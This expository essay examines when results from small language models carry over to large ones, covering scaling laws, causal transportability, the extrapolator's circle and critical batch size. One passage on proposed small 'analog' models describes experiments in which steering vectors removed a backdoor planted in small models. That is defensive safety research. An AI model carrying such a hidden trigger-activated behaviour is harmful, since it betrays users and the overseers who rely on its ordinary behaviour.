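# Scale-Independent Mechanisms as Grounds for Trusting Small-Model Results

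## What small models are used to find out

A small-model result is a finding about language models that researchers obtain on models far smaller than the ones they want to know about. Such results make up much of the research on how these models learn, since a single training run at the largest scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A result transfers if it also holds, in some stated respect, at the larger scale. Researchers who cannot run the large experiment often use the explanation of a finding to argue that it transfers. For example, a small model may fail to recall certain facts because its training text seldom mentions them. That explanation does not involve the model's size, and the facts would be just as rare in that text if the model were a hundred times larger. The causal process behind a finding is its mechanism, and a mechanism is scale-independent if it stays the same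 when a named axis of scale changes.

The companies that build the largest models face a version of the same problem. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that developers have to settle design questions for models so large that they can train them only once. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has called experiments on the training method essential before a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

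### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions involving adjustable numerical weights, called parameters. The parameter count, N, is the number of these weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the computation at the current one, and a network that processes each token's position separately. A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is how many numbers represent each token in a layer. In a standard transformer, the parameter count N is roughly 12 × depth × width², excluding the tables that convert tokens into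 numbers and back, so 40 layers of width 5,120 give about 12.6 billion parameters. Doubling the depth doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it, and two models with the same N can have quite different depths and widths.

Training begins with random weights. The model's error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gives it one half has a loss of about 0.69. Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating, for each batch of text, how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss on that batch, and then moving all the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces it. D is the total number of tokens processed this way.

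Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set, for instance to make the model follow instructions. In-context learning is when the model does better at a task because the prompt contains examples of it. It involves no training, so the weights don't change.

Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter chooses before training. The learning rate sets the length of each step, the batch size sets how much text contributes to a step, and weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. König and colleagues use the term "training recipe" for everything about training that an experimenter can control, including the architecture, data, hyperparameters and random seeds. A scaling recipe is a rule for adjusting the training recipe as models grow, and a proxy model is one that takes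 little compute to train and follows the scaled-down recipe.

### The scaling law and the compute-optimal rule

Pretraining loss falls with N and D in a regular way. The most widely used formula for this regularity, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, appears in Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, with other letters. It is

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

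L0 is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate the positive constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the losses of finished training runs. The exponents determine how fast the penalties shrink. If a were 0.3, a tenfold increase in N would cut the parameter penalty in half. The data penalty would stay the same, so enlarging the model without adding text can never bring the loss below L0 + B/D^b.

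Parameters and tokens both cost computation. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about four more. The training compute C is therefore close to 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. With a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The formula gives the lowest loss where

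a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

which is the point at which one per cent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. It follows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)), while the part of the loss above L0 falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), the power law that Lourie and colleagues also state.

If the two exponents are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute and the data ratio D/N stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at the same rate, whereas an earlier law by Kaplan and colleagues had parameters growing faster than data. The common rule of thumb is that the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so 6ND becomes 120N². Developers often train well past this ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

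The formula works for surprisingly small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the prediction at 268 million. They recovered a scaling law, provided the hyperparameters at each size were close to the best possible. They caution that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they recommend small experiments more for understanding qualitatively how a model scales than for predicting its loss.

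### How large the gap is

A model with 13 billion parameters is large by the standards of much academic work. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10^22 operations (6 × 13 billion × 260 billion). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and in September 2026 still listed that training run as the largest known. That is about 25,000 times as many operations as the 13-billion-parameter model needs.

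The table compares this with other runs. The first three rows use the 6ND estimate at 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

| Training run | Operations | Factor below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters, 80 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^15 | 260 billion |
| 268 million parameters, 5.4 billion tokens | 8.6 × 10^18 | 58 million |
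| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10^22 | 25,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $490 million. It based this estimate on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. Epoch AI says that the uncertainty is significant and that the xAI public statements it relied on are often vague. If cost were proportional to the number of operations, the 13-billion-parameter run would cost about $20,000.

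If the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor of two or three, the researcher's position would hardly change. The gap to the models in use today is probably more than 25,000-fold, since Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers disclose little, and for several closed models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no number and says only that training probably exceeded 10^25 operations.

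A gap in compute is a gap in both model size and training data. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 25,000 times the compute means about 157 times the parameters and 157 times the tokens, or roughly 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. (This is only an illustration, and Grok 4's actual split between parameters and tokens may be quite different.) A small-model result that holds at such a target has held through increases in both, and the reasons to expect it to hold with a larger model may not apply to more training data.

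### What it means for an effect to carry over

Most small-model results concern the consequences of some choice: a different learning rate, an extra source of mathematical text, the removal of certain documents. König and colleagues treat every such choice as a treatment, in the sense the word has in a medical trial, and define its effect under a given recipe as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

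Here ψ is the training recipe, a is the treatment (not the exponent above), y is the outcome, such as the loss or a benchmark score, and ∅ means leaving the recipe unchanged. E is the average over random variation between runs. The effect is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe held fixed.

An effect is defined relative to a recipe. A small-model result is externally valid if the effect under the small recipe ψ′ equals the effect under the target recipe ψ, that is, if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). A controlled experiment can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a treatment causes an outcome in small models and still leave entirely open whether the effect is the same under the target recipe. König and colleagues add that experiments on small models alone can never settle this, because checking the equality requires at least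 some runs at a larger scale.

Attempts to predict the behavior of large models from small ones have had mixed results so far. Developers accurately predicted the performance of one 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But several groups report that scaling laws for parameter count and amount of training data hold only while the composition of the data stays the same. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, so there is no effect to measure in smaller models.

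Failures of external validity are easy to confuse with failures of construct validity. To learn how much private information a model retains from pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text, going over it several times. This tends to overstate the leakage, because a model in pretraining typically trains on each document once and forgets early ones. The discrepancy would exist with a model of any size, because the experiment replaces pretraining with fine-tuning, which takes less compute but is a different treatment. König and colleagues class this as a threat to construct validity.

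Requiring an effect to be exactly equal in small and large models is strict, and researchers usually claim something weaker. Four separate things may transfer from small models to large ones: the direction of an effect, its size, a numerical threshold, and the explanation.

Under the scaling law, a change can improve models of every size but improve large ones by much less. An architectural change that lowered only the constant A, by a tenth, would reduce the loss by 0.1 × A/N^a at every N. With an exponent of 0.3, the improvement in a model with 157 times the parameters would be only a little over a fifth as large. The direction of an effect can also change with scale. Simplified training text that is easy to learn from but lacks some of what ordinary text contains might lower A but raise L0 slightly. Small models would benefit, but beyond a certain N the parameter penalty would be so small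 that the increase in L0 would outweigh its reduction, and the change would do harm. Both cases are hypothetical, but the second shows why even a claim about direction needs support.

In practice, claims about direction tend to rest on a trend across several model sizes. Lourie and colleagues used small models to study where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range. They found that placing these layers before the main computation in each block works better as models grow. This conclusion does not depend on predicting any model's exact loss.

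A threshold is a number at which behaviour changes, such as the learning rate above which training becomes unstable or the count of mentions a fact needs before a model can recall it. These numbers tend not to transfer from small models to large ones. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models get larger, as König and colleagues note, so a value copied from a small model will tend to be too high. A rule for how the number changes with scale may still carry over, and much of the work on scaling laws consists of looking for such rules.

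An explanation found in a small model can hold for a large one even when the numbers differ. A large model might recall a fact after far fewer mentions than a small one needs, but both could still learn frequent facts first because those facts appear more often. Similar numbers are weak evidence of a shared explanation, since two models can show effects of the same size for different reasons. A mechanism therefore most directly supports a claim about explanation. A claim about direction, size or threshold needs further premises, and the full argument has four.

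König and colleagues allow that theory can support an experiment's validity when the large-scale check is missing, and an appeal to a scale-independent mechanism is an attempt to supply such a theory. Anyone making this appeal has to specify what "scale" means, whether parameter count, width, depth, training tokens or the data ratio, because a process can depend on one of these but not another. These arguments mostly rely on three kinds of mechanism. A data statistic is a measurable property of the training data, such as how often a fact occurs, and it has the same value whatever model trains on the data. A property of gradient-based training is a regularity in how gradient descent changes weights, such as a tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and it may hold for networks of any size trained this way. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an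 identifiable computation, and circuits of one type may form in models of very different sizes. One example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.

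## The argument from mechanism to transfer, premise by premise

A mechanism can be independent of parameter count and still fail to produce the same result in a larger model. The larger model may lack something that the mechanism needs, or contain another process that works against it. Written out in full, the argument for transfer has four premises:

1. Mechanism M produces finding F in the small model.
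2. Nothing that M takes as input changes with parameter count.
3. The conditions that M needs persist at the target scale.
4. No other mechanism grows there enough to cancel M or replace it.

If all four are true, F holds at the target scale.

M's inputs are the quantities that determine its result, such as how often a fact occurs in the training text. The conditions are whatever else M needs to turn those inputs into F. Researchers usually state the inputs in their explanation, but the conditions are easier to overlook because they may hold in every model the researchers have trained.

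### How each premise can fail

Suppose that a body of training text contains 100 documents that quote a certain line of verse and then name its author. Ninety of them name a famous poet, wrongly, and ten name the real author. A team trains a model with 100 million parameters on this text, asks it who wrote the line, and finds that it gives the famous poet a probability of about 0.9. That is F. The team's explanation, M, is that training makes the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If the model gives the wrong name a probability p and the right name 1 − p, its average loss at that point in the documents is

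−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.9, where it equals about 0.33. The parameter count appears nowhere in this calculation, and the team concludes that a model a thousand times larger will make the same mistake.

The explanation may be wrong, which would make premise 1 false. Perhaps the team counted only part of the text, and 90 per cent of the documents in the full text name the real author. Perhaps the small model never learned the line, and it names the famous poet for any verse it doesn't recognise. A larger model that does learn the line would then follow the true proportions and answer correctly. The team would be right that M doesn't depend on size, but M would not have caused the small model's mistake.

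Premise 2 holds for models trained on the same text, because the proportions of right and wrong attributions are then the same for each model. But a team that follows the compute-optimal rule trains a larger model on more text, and the additional text might include scholarly editions that name the real author 400 times. Wrong attributions would then fall from 90 per cent of the total to 18 per cent, so premise 2 would be false for the smaller and larger models.

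Premise 3 can fail even if the text stays the same. M works only if the model treats all 100 documents alike. Suppose the ten correct ones are academic articles and the other ninety come from greeting-card websites. A model that can tell the two kinds apart can predict the right name in the articles and the wrong name on the websites, which lowers the loss at that point from 0.33 to almost zero. Training pushes any model with enough capacity to learn this distinction, but a small model may have no room for one so rare. The large model learns it and gives the right author when someone asks about the line in academic language.

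Now suppose the line mentions a railway and the famous poet died before railways existed. A large model may have learned enough about both to infer that he can't have written it. M still favours the famous poet, but the inference outweighs it, so premise 4 is false. Premise 4 also excludes replacement, in which F survives with a different cause. For example, if the large model's developers fine-tuned it on a collection of popular quotations that contained the same error, it would still name the famous poet, but correcting the ninety documents would no longer change its answer.

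How much premise 4 has to exclude depends on the claim. Suppose the contributions of different mechanisms add up, M lowers accuracy by 10 points at every model size, and another mechanism, absent from small models, raises it by 4 points in large ones. Large models then lose only 6 points, so the direction of the effect transfers but its size doesn't.

The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. A researcher who is 90 per cent confident in each premise, given the ones before it, can be only about 66 per cent confident that all four are true (0.9⁴). F might hold for some other reason, so 66 per cent is the minimum for the researcher's confidence in F.

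### Fitted trends and tested sizes

Researchers also argue for transfer without any mechanism. They may measure an outcome at several sizes, fit a curve, and extrapolate to the target size. Or they may find the same result at every size they try and expect it to continue. Both arguments work only if the untested sizes resemble the tested ones. König and colleagues remark that announcing a "scaling law" usually means claiming that experiments on small models are valid at larger scales.

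Suppose the team in the quotation case measures probabilities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87 for the wrong author, in models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters. All three models make the mistake, so the team might expect every larger model to make it too, but three measurements can't settle how the probability changes with size. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of parameter count gives about 0.83 at a trillion parameters. If the drop instead keeps doubling at each step, as it did between these models, the probability at a trillion will be 0.59.

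Given the mechanism, the drop may occur because the larger models are beginning to separate the two kinds of document. The team could test this by putting the question to each model in academic and in casual language. If the difference between the answers widens with size, the decline has an identified cause and will probably continue. A mechanism can thus justify the shape of a fitted curve and indicate where it might bend. It can also give a reason to think that the tested sizes resemble the target in the respect that matters. Measurements at several sizes, in turn, help test the mechanism. If the result stays the same when N changes and the inputs do not, that is evidence that M's conditions hold over that range.

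The argument does not cover behaviour that small models never show, because premise 1 requires a finding. The absence itself can serve as the finding, as evidence that large models won't show the behaviour either, but only when the reason for the absence is independent of size. A model trained on text containing no Basque will not write Basque, however many parameters it has. But if a small model can't complete a long proof, the likely reason is its limited capacity, and that limitation does not persist at the target scale.

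### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied the same kind of inference in animal experiments and social policy. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel asked when researchers may extend a causal relationship from a population they have studied to one they can't study directly. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott quotes and discusses the book's main arguments with language model research in mind.

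The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relationship carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the two populations, because they will then know of few differences between them. The policy also gives no guidance once researchers find a difference.

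Steel's own approach relies on mechanisms. A result from rats applies to humans if the process that produced it works the same way in both. But to establish this, researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of the process in humans, and if they had that, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Critics of animal research, including the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, had raised it before him. LaFollette and Shanks distinguished hypothetical models, which are animals that only suggest ideas to test in humans, from causal models, which have to share the relevant human causes closely enough to test those ideas. *Evaluating animal models* calls this classification flawed but accepts that the concern about extrapolation has lasted.

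The circle affects premises 3 and 4 more than premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is about the small model, where researchers can experiment freely. They can often check premise 2 by examining the training text and the scaling recipe, without using a large model. Premises 3 and 4 are about the target, and someone who could fully verify them could probably have looked for F there directly.

Steel replies that researchers need to compare only the stages where a significant difference is likely to arise, without knowing the whole process in the target. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more cancer, but this is only a correlation, and an experiment to confirm the cause would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore had to decide whether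 humans respond more like rats or more like mice.

How an animal breaks down a compound often determines whether the compound causes cancer, so researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize the poison. The first phase was similar in all three species. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and the cells then developed an unusual number of mutations of one kind. The same mutations appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better model of humans than the mouse. Human cells also had more of the DNA attachments than rats did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in people, although Trott notes that the difference might partly come from comparing cells in a dish with living animals.

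In the quotation case, the team can use the method to decide which stages to check. If the large and small models learn from the same text, the team doesn't need to compare the proportions. The models are likely to differ in whether they separate academic documents from greeting-card sites, and the team can investigate this in a finished large model by asking the question in two styles. This takes far less computation than training a large model with and without the ninety wrong documents.

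Researchers can compare a single late stage if any difference in the earlier stages would have to show up there. This condition is hard to meet in language models, because one mechanism can replace another without changing the answer.

Philosophers disagree about how widely Steel's method, comparative process tracing, applies. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* describes it as the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may be possible without it. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) is more pessimistic and considers the method unlikely to help in typical policy applications. It also finds that recent econometric methods fall into the extrapolator's circle, because they require so much information about the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

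Language models are in one respect easier to study than people or economies. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and internal activation of a network throughout training. Anyone who has the large model can therefore compare it with a small one in detail. Researchers outside the company that trained a closed model usually have only its outputs, so the circle is much harder for them to escape.

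Part of the theory that Simon and colleagues describe concerns networks in the limit of very large width or depth, and they expect it to break down in many small-scale cases. A regularity derived for very large networks may therefore be present at the target scale but absent from the small model. In that case, premise 1 is false, and whatever the small model shows has another cause.

### Transportability

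Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on causal inference, gave the problem a mathematical form. They observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) instead sets out the assumptions under which a result can be carried over. A causal effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for the target population using experiments on the study population and only observational data from the target.

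Their method starts from a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it. For each way the two populations may differ, the researchers add a square labelled S and draw an arrow from it to the variable whose mechanism may differ. Leaving out such an arrow also makes an assumption, that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations.

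Their example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram has arrows from age to treatment, from age to outcome and from treatment to outcome, and a square S with an arrow to age. There is no arrow from S to the outcome, so people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Under this assumption the effect in New York is

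P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z age. An asterisk marks a quantity for New York, and do(x) means that an experimenter assigned the treatment rather than observing who took it. The formula weights the Los Angeles results for each age group by New York's age distribution. If the treatment helped 10 per cent of people under 50 and 30 per cent of older people, it would help 20 per cent in a city where the groups were equal in size and 24 per cent in one where 70 per cent of people were over 50.

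The quotation case has a similar structure. The treatment is a change in the proportion of wrong attributions in the text, the ability to separate the two kinds of document takes the place of age, and S is the difference in size between the models. To apply the formula, the team must measure in small models how the answer depends on the text at each level of this ability, and then weight the results by the large model's ability. The doctors can find plenty of older people in Los Angeles, but there may be no small model that separates the documents as well as large models do, and then the small experiments can't supply the numbers that the formula requires.

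Where S points shows which premise fails. An arrow from S to one of M's inputs violates premise 2, and an arrow to one of its conditions violates premise 3. In either case, the result may still be usable after an adjustment like the one for age. When another mechanism grows with size and acts on the outcome directly, S points to the outcome itself and premise 4 is false. Unless researchers make a further assumption, such as that the mechanisms' contributions add up, the small experiment is then of no use and they have to learn the effect from the target.

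Data alone cannot show where S belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, with which it is correlated, and proficiency has no influence on the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies without adjustment if New Yorkers differ in proficiency only because they acquire the skill at a younger age, but it may need adjustment if they differ because they are older. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so knowledge of which mechanisms the populations share has to come from elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim call such knowledge a prerequisite for any attempt to justify transferring findings.

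Pearl and Bareinboim's method thus does not remove the extrapolator's circle, but it narrows what a researcher has to know about the target. It helps least with mechanisms that exist only in the larger model. Pearl and Bareinboim normally assume that both populations share one causal diagram. They can often relax this assumption by starting from the target's diagram, but for a large model that diagram would have to include any process that small models lack.

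### Small models as evidence about large ones

Some researchers think transfer is common enough to base regulation on it. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the company Martian, propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" with between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the large model's parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and also train it to reproduce the large model's outputs, which is called distillation. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues say that such methods "reliably transfer".

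Most of their direct evidence concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment they describe, a steering vector removed a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that researchers had planted in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The vector also cut the response to the trigger from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent when it was carried over to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In another experiment, seven vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion.

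The largest increase in size in these experiments is eightfold, whereas the proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than their originals. The researchers also had to translate each vector from one model's internal representation to the other's, and they fitted the translation using both models. The results are good evidence that premise 3 held for those pairs, but a company could use this method on its own models, while an outsider with only the analog couldn't fit the translation.

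Upadhyay and colleagues give two general reasons for expecting transfer over larger gaps. One is that neural networks seem to develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow, perhaps because they all learn from the same regularities in the data. This supports premise 3, because if a large model represents a concept much as a small one does, it contains the representation that the method acts on. But if representations converge with size, small models have converged the least. The other reason is that features, in their view, stay stable across sizes, even though small networks pack several features into the same neurons and larger ones gradually give each feature its own direction. A method that relies on how a model stores its features could still stop working. Similar representations are also no evidence for premise 4, since a large model can share a concept with a small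 one and have additional processes that use it differently.

Their other reason is that capabilities improve smoothly with size. Smooth improvement makes sudden changes less likely, but an effect can still shrink to nothing or reverse gradually. Overall performance can also improve smoothly while one mechanism replaces another. Most scaling laws describe pretraining loss, as König and colleagues note, while attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. Smooth scaling therefore gives little support to premise 4.

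An analog would have an advantage over an ordinary small model because it would share its training data with the original, which removes one common way for premise 2 to fail. Distillation would also pass on some of the original's behaviour, but training a model to give the same outputs doesn't ensure that it computes them in the same way. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which emerge only in the largest models could limit transfer, and they ask for continued testing with the companies that own those models.

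König and colleagues object that experiments on small models alone never show whether an effect holds at scale. They are right about premises 3 and 4, and more small experiments would not answer the objection. It is less decisive against the argument as a whole, because the argument also draws on facts about the training text and on theory about gradient descent. They also accept that a field can gradually learn which kinds of result tend to hold at scale, as it has for the pretraining loss. Such a track record is useful even when nobody can explain why the results held.

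Examining large models that have already been released gives some evidence about the target without the cost of training one, but it weakens the causal conclusion. Newer models differ from older ones in their data as well as their architecture, so an effect of one may be mistaken for an effect of the other. A team that found the famous poet missing from a large model's answers might attribute the absence to the model's size when the developers had corrected the training text.

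In practice the two sides differ mainly over what to assume before anyone has checked. Upadhyay and colleagues come close to simple induction, presuming that a method will transfer because representations converge. König and colleagues would leave the question open. Trott suggests that how much error is acceptable in an extrapolation depends on its downsides and benefits, which vary widely here. If a company tries a steering vector on its own large model and it fails, the company has lost one experiment. If a regulator accepts a safety method because it worked on the analog, and nobody tests it on the original, a false premise may go unnoticed until the large model is in use.

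## Telling model size apart from the amount of training data

A result that is independent of parameter count can still depend on the amount of training text. In the quotation case, the scholarly editions came with the larger training set, regardless of parameter count.

Researchers often can't tell the two apart because they train their models by the compute-optimal rule. N and D then rise together, and any outcome that follows one follows the other just as closely. If an outcome y equals k · N^p · D^q, then in a series where D = 20N,

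y = k · 20^q · N^(p+q)

The measurements determine only the sum p + q. Training models of more sizes makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from parameters and how much from tokens.

Some published trends don't separate the effects of model size and the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of selecting web text for pretraining and concludes that larger models need less aggressive filtering. It was best to keep the top 3 per cent of the text at a budget of 10^20 operations and the top 30 per cent at 10^23. But compute rises with both model size and the amount of training data. Large models may benefit from more varied text because they have the capacity to learn it, or long training runs may need it whatever the model's size. A trend against compute doesn't distinguish between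 these explanations, and the difference matters to someone who plans to train a small model for a long time.

### Four runs instead of two

The smallest experiment that separates the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data uses two model sizes and two amounts of text. The table gives the data ratio and training compute for each combination.

| | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
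|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | ratio 20, 1.2 × 10^18 operations | ratio 200, 1.2 × 10^19 operations |
| 1 billion parameters | ratio 2, 1.2 × 10^19 operations | ratio 20, 1.2 × 10^20 operations |

A compute-optimal series contains only the top-left and bottom-right runs. Suppose the small model in this series recalls 10 per cent of a list of facts after 2 billion tokens, and the large one recalls 40 per cent after 20 billion. The other two runs swap the amounts of training data. If parameters alone are responsible for the improvement, the small model will still recall 10 per cent after 20 billion tokens, and the large one will still recall 40 per cent after 2 billion. If tokens alone are responsible, the small model will recall 40 per cent and the large one 10 per cent. If both recall 10 per cent, the improvement needs a large model and a lot of text together.

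An outcome that depends only on the ratio of training data to model size is easier to misread. Its value might be 10 in both compute-optimal runs, 30 at a ratio of 200 and 3 at a ratio of 2. A team that trained only the compute-optimal pair would see no change over a hundredfold increase in compute and might conclude that the result doesn't depend on scale.

The two extra runs together take a fifth of the compute of the largest run. Even a partial version helps, such as when researchers studying poisoned training data repeated some runs with half and double the usual amount of text. Each run has to be complete, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. A copy saved 2 billion tokens into a 20-billion-token run has not gone through that stage, so it is not equivalent to a finished 2-billion-token run.

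### The critical batch size

Researchers have separated N from D in this way for the critical batch size. A larger batch gives each step of gradient descent a less noisy estimate of the direction that lowers the loss, and many chips can process its parts at once, so large batches shorten training. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Above the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that further examples add little, so doubling the batch saves fewer steps and more text is needed to reach the same loss.

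Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, made this precise. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, they consider the lowest loss it can reach with the best choice of batch size. Let f(B) be the number of steps it needs to reach that loss with batch size B. If doubling the batch always halved the steps, f(B) would be D/B. The critical batch size is the largest B for which

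f(B) ≤ 1.2 · D/B

which allows 20 per cent more steps, and therefore 20 per cent more text, than perfect scaling. For example, if a model needs 16,000 steps with batches of 256 text sequences, perfect scaling predicts 2,000 steps with batches of 2,048. If it really needs 2,400, its critical batch size is 2,048. The 20 per cent is a convention, and other researchers use other values.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They first increased model size and training data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then varied model size with the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, and finally varied the data from 0.28 to 4 times the compute-optimal amount with model size fixed at 302 million parameters. Planning a gradual reduction of the learning rate was impractical because they couldn't know in advance how many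 steps a run would need to reach its target loss. Instead, they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which worked about as well.

Their fits for the critical batch size, with N in millions and batches counted in sequences of 512 tokens, were

B* = 93.2 · N^0.47 when D grew with N

B* = 621 · N^0.087 when D stayed fixed

From 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the critical batch size rises from about 985 to 2,610 sequences under the first formula, but only from about 960 to 1,150 under the second. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critical batch size grew as D^0.47 with N fixed. Nearly all the growth in the compute-optimal series thus came from the additional text. The exponents are approximate. Each fit used only a handful of models, and the separate exponents for N and D add up to 0.56, while the series in which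 both grew gave 0.47.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for each half of the result. As networks of certain standard types get wider, their behaviour during training approaches a limit. For a fixed batch size and number of steps, two sufficiently wide networks reach almost the same loss, so the critical batch size should stop growing with width. The theorem gives no minimum width, but the approximation should improve as networks get wider. The argument about data comes from linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling. In that setting, the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent that depends on the structure of the data.

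Later measurements have largely confirmed that the critical batch size hardly depends on N. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras tested data ratios from 20 to 1,280 with a different dataset, architecture and learning-rate schedule. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum amount of text, and found that it grew roughly as D^0.5 regardless of model size. The batch size that gives the lowest loss also depended only on D, growing roughly as D^0.4.

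Their results also explain why earlier researchers linked batch size to other quantities. Kaplan and colleagues expressed the critical batch size as a function of the loss, and DeepSeek fitted the best batch size to compute C, as 0.292 · C^0.3271 tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that such formulas work only for models that have the same size or the same data ratio. For the same amount of text, DeepSeek's formula gives a batch 4.5 times as large for a model with 100 times the parameters, although the best batch size should be the same. The batch sizes it gives for common model sizes mostly fell between the best and the critical batch size, so the error did little harm.

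*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 7 billion parameters. The team took saved copies of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models from different stages of training, continued each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. In both the 1-billion and the 7-billion model, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result about model size but complicates their result about the amount of training data. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether a critical batch size that levels off during training would produce the square-root growth found by comparing whole runs.

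They also tested a common explanation, that the critical batch size equals the gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients differ between examples relative to the size of their average. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it didn't follow the same trend over training. The evidence for the regularity is therefore stronger than the evidence for this mechanism.

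Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the data term of the scaling law with separate terms for the batch size in tokens, M, and the number of steps, K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

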